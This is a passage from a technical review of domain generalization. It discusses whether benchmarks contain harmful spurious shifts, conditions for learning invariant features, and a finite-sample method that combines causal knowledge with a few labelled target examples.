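with s = 1 in training. Using both x and r was better in a test domain with s = 1, but using x alone was better with s = −1. If a and b are 1 and each variable has variance 1, the squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² with both features and 1 + s² with x alone. Leaving out r therefore pays only when s falls below 1/2, so the association has to lose more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but their equation makes it a cause of y with a changing effect. The simulation really shows the benefit of leaving out unstable features, causal or not.

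### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks cannot test robustness to spurious associations. If the shift made those associations harmful, models that relied on them more would be more accurate in the training domains but less accurate in the new one. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined show the pattern.

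An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024), says that causal features predict better in a new domain only if the spurious association reverses or becomes weak enough there. Suppose that, in a version of the coloured digits, shape gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour does so 90% of the time in training and 80% in a new domain. A network that follows colour loses 10 percentage points of accuracy in the new domain but still beats one that follows shape. Shape is the better choice only if colour is right less than 75% of the time. A large drop in accuracy, the criterion for including a dataset in WILDS, is therefore not enough to show that a model should have ignored a feature.

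Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in images that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

Averages can also hide harm within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-domain accuracy do worse. A deliberate search will often find some such examples, but the groups they found sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

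These findings weaken the negative benchmark results as evidence against causal features, but they do not show that causal methods work. IRM and CORAL scored about 10% on the coloured digits with reversed colours, where the shift is certainly harmful, and ordinary training scored the same. A benchmark chosen because ordinary training fails on it also cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur in practice.

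### Worst cases and too few domains

The standard guarantee for causal features is that predicting Y from its direct causes gives the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features, provided all those causes are observed and Y's mechanism never changes. Benchmarks mostly report averages over a few moderate shifts, where another predictor can easily do better. Average and worst-case results differed for the method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), which was merely competitive in average accuracy on real datasets but beat all the alternatives in the worst domain.

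Even a suitable benchmark may have too few training domains to identify the invariant features. Vuong and colleagues set out conditions for a classifier to be optimal in every domain. They assume that an input never leaves it unclear what its causal factors imply for the label, and that the training domains together cover every value of those factors. Two conditions are then necessary:

- The classifier is optimal in every training domain.
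- The encoder keeps all the input's information about the invariant features.

Optimality in every training domain becomes sufficient when combined with any one of the following:

- The encoder's output depends only on the causal factors.
- The training domains together contain every combination of causal and nuisance factors.
- The classifier stays optimal after every transformation that leaves the invariant features unchanged.

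A team with few domains cannot verify any of these additional conditions. In the eleven-clinic example, the second condition fails because no nurse photographs a suspected case without the brighter flash. The team would notice this only if it already suspected the flash might be a problem.

Vuong and colleagues argue that matching methods are designed to meet a sufficient condition that cannot be checked, and that they often lose information about the invariant features in the process. In the results they cite, ensembles, which combine several networks or average one network's weights during training, perform much better than ordinary training. They attribute this to ensembles keeping more of the necessary information. If so, a team with few domains may gain more by preserving information than by removing whatever differs between domains.

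### Causal knowledge plus a few labelled examples

A small labelled sample from the new domain can replace some of the missing knowledge. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge helps make better use of such a sample. They study linear regression with n_P examples from the source and a much smaller number, n_Q, from the target. When the causal graph or what has shifted is only partly known, there is a collection I of feature sets that might be invariant. The task is to find which of these sets predicts well in the target.

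Their example has two causes of Y and two effects, with independent noise of variance 1:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,  X₃ = Y + noise,  X₄ = Y + noise

In the target domain, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t, while the equation for X₄ stays the same. The table gives the squared error in the target for predictors trained on the source.

| Features used | Error in the target | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
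|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best for shifts below about 1.2. Above that, the best set is both causes plus the effect that has not shifted. A non-causal feature also predicted best in the earlier simulation with ten binary causes. If the team has two source domains that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone, which is a true cause but the worst predictor in the table.

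Kostin and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. Train one predictor per candidate set on the source data, and split the target sample in half.
2. Fit an ordinary regression to the first half, using all the features. Discard any candidate whose predictions are too far from this regression's, and if none survives, return the regression itself.
3. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average chosen to predict well.
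4. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat step 3 with the rest until the collection stops changing.

Step 2 protects against negative transfer, where source data make the result worse than training on the target sample alone.

How well this works depends on the risk margins. A predictor's excess error is its squared error in the target minus that of the best linear predictor there. The margin Δ of a candidate is its excess error minus the best candidate's. Suppose that source data are plentiful, that the best candidate's excess error is small, and that every other candidate has a margin of at least the order of

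log |I| / n_Q

where |I| is the number of candidates. With high probability, the procedure then does as well as the best candidate or the usual guarantee for target-only regression, whichever is better. With d features, that guarantee is an excess error of order d/n_Q.

Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample has a weaker guarantee, which requires margins of order √(log |I| / n_Q). For 512 candidates and a margin of 0.1, this guarantee needs about 620 labelled target examples instead of 62, ignoring constants.

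Below the threshold, the knowledge is of little use. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates and unlimited source data. If n_Q is less than a constant divided by Δ, for any algorithm there is a source and target on which its excess error is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability. It remains open whether the factor log |I| is necessary for larger collections.

Larger shifts make the choice of features easier. In linear models without hidden confounders, when the target differs by additive shifts of size t, the error of an invariant set stays constant while the error of other sets grows like t², barring exact coincidences. About log |I| / t² target examples are therefore enough to reject the unstable sets. But the theorem also requires at least on the order of d log d examples, whatever the margins. That minimum is easy to meet with four features and much harder with the thousands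 in a typical image representation.

Kostin and colleagues simulated the four-variable example with four and eight labelled target examples. Causal knowledge made the most difference at medium shifts, where starting from more candidate subsets led to larger errors. At large shifts, starting from all 16 subsets worked as well as starting from the correct one, because the target sample was enough to reject the bad candidates.

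Two experiments on real data are presented as support for the theory. The first predicts sensor readings in a light tunnel, a physical device whose parts researchers can manipulate. It uses three source domains and a target domain produced by an intervention absent from the sources. The candidate feature sets are those that passed a test of invariance across the sources. The second experiment predicts the expression of one gene from nine others in single cells. Hidden confounding was so strong that no set passed the invariance test, so the procedure started from all 512 subsets of the nine genes. The gene experiment therefore tests the selection procedure but not the value of causal knowledge.

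### What accuracy shows about effects

As with the sleeping pills, a predictor can be accurate in a new domain and still be wrong about effects. In the example with the hidden quantity U, suppose that U is 20 in a new domain. Y then averages −20, and the pooled line predicts −18.8 on average. A line with the correct slope of 1, fitted to the same pooled data, predicts +10. The pooled line gets the direction of the effect wrong but is far more accurate, because it reflects the relation between X and U.

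Low accuracy doesn't show that an effect has changed, either. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 in all three domains, but the line with the correct slope misses the new domain's average by 30 because U has changed.

When a test domain results from an intervention, as in the light tunnel, accuracy there is evidence of how well a model predicts that intervention's effects. Suppose someone in domain 2 sets X to 12 instead of its usual value of about 10. Y rises from about −10 to −8, while the pooled line's prediction falls from −9.6 to −11.5. Testing under this intervention would reveal an error that testing in more domains where X follows U would not.
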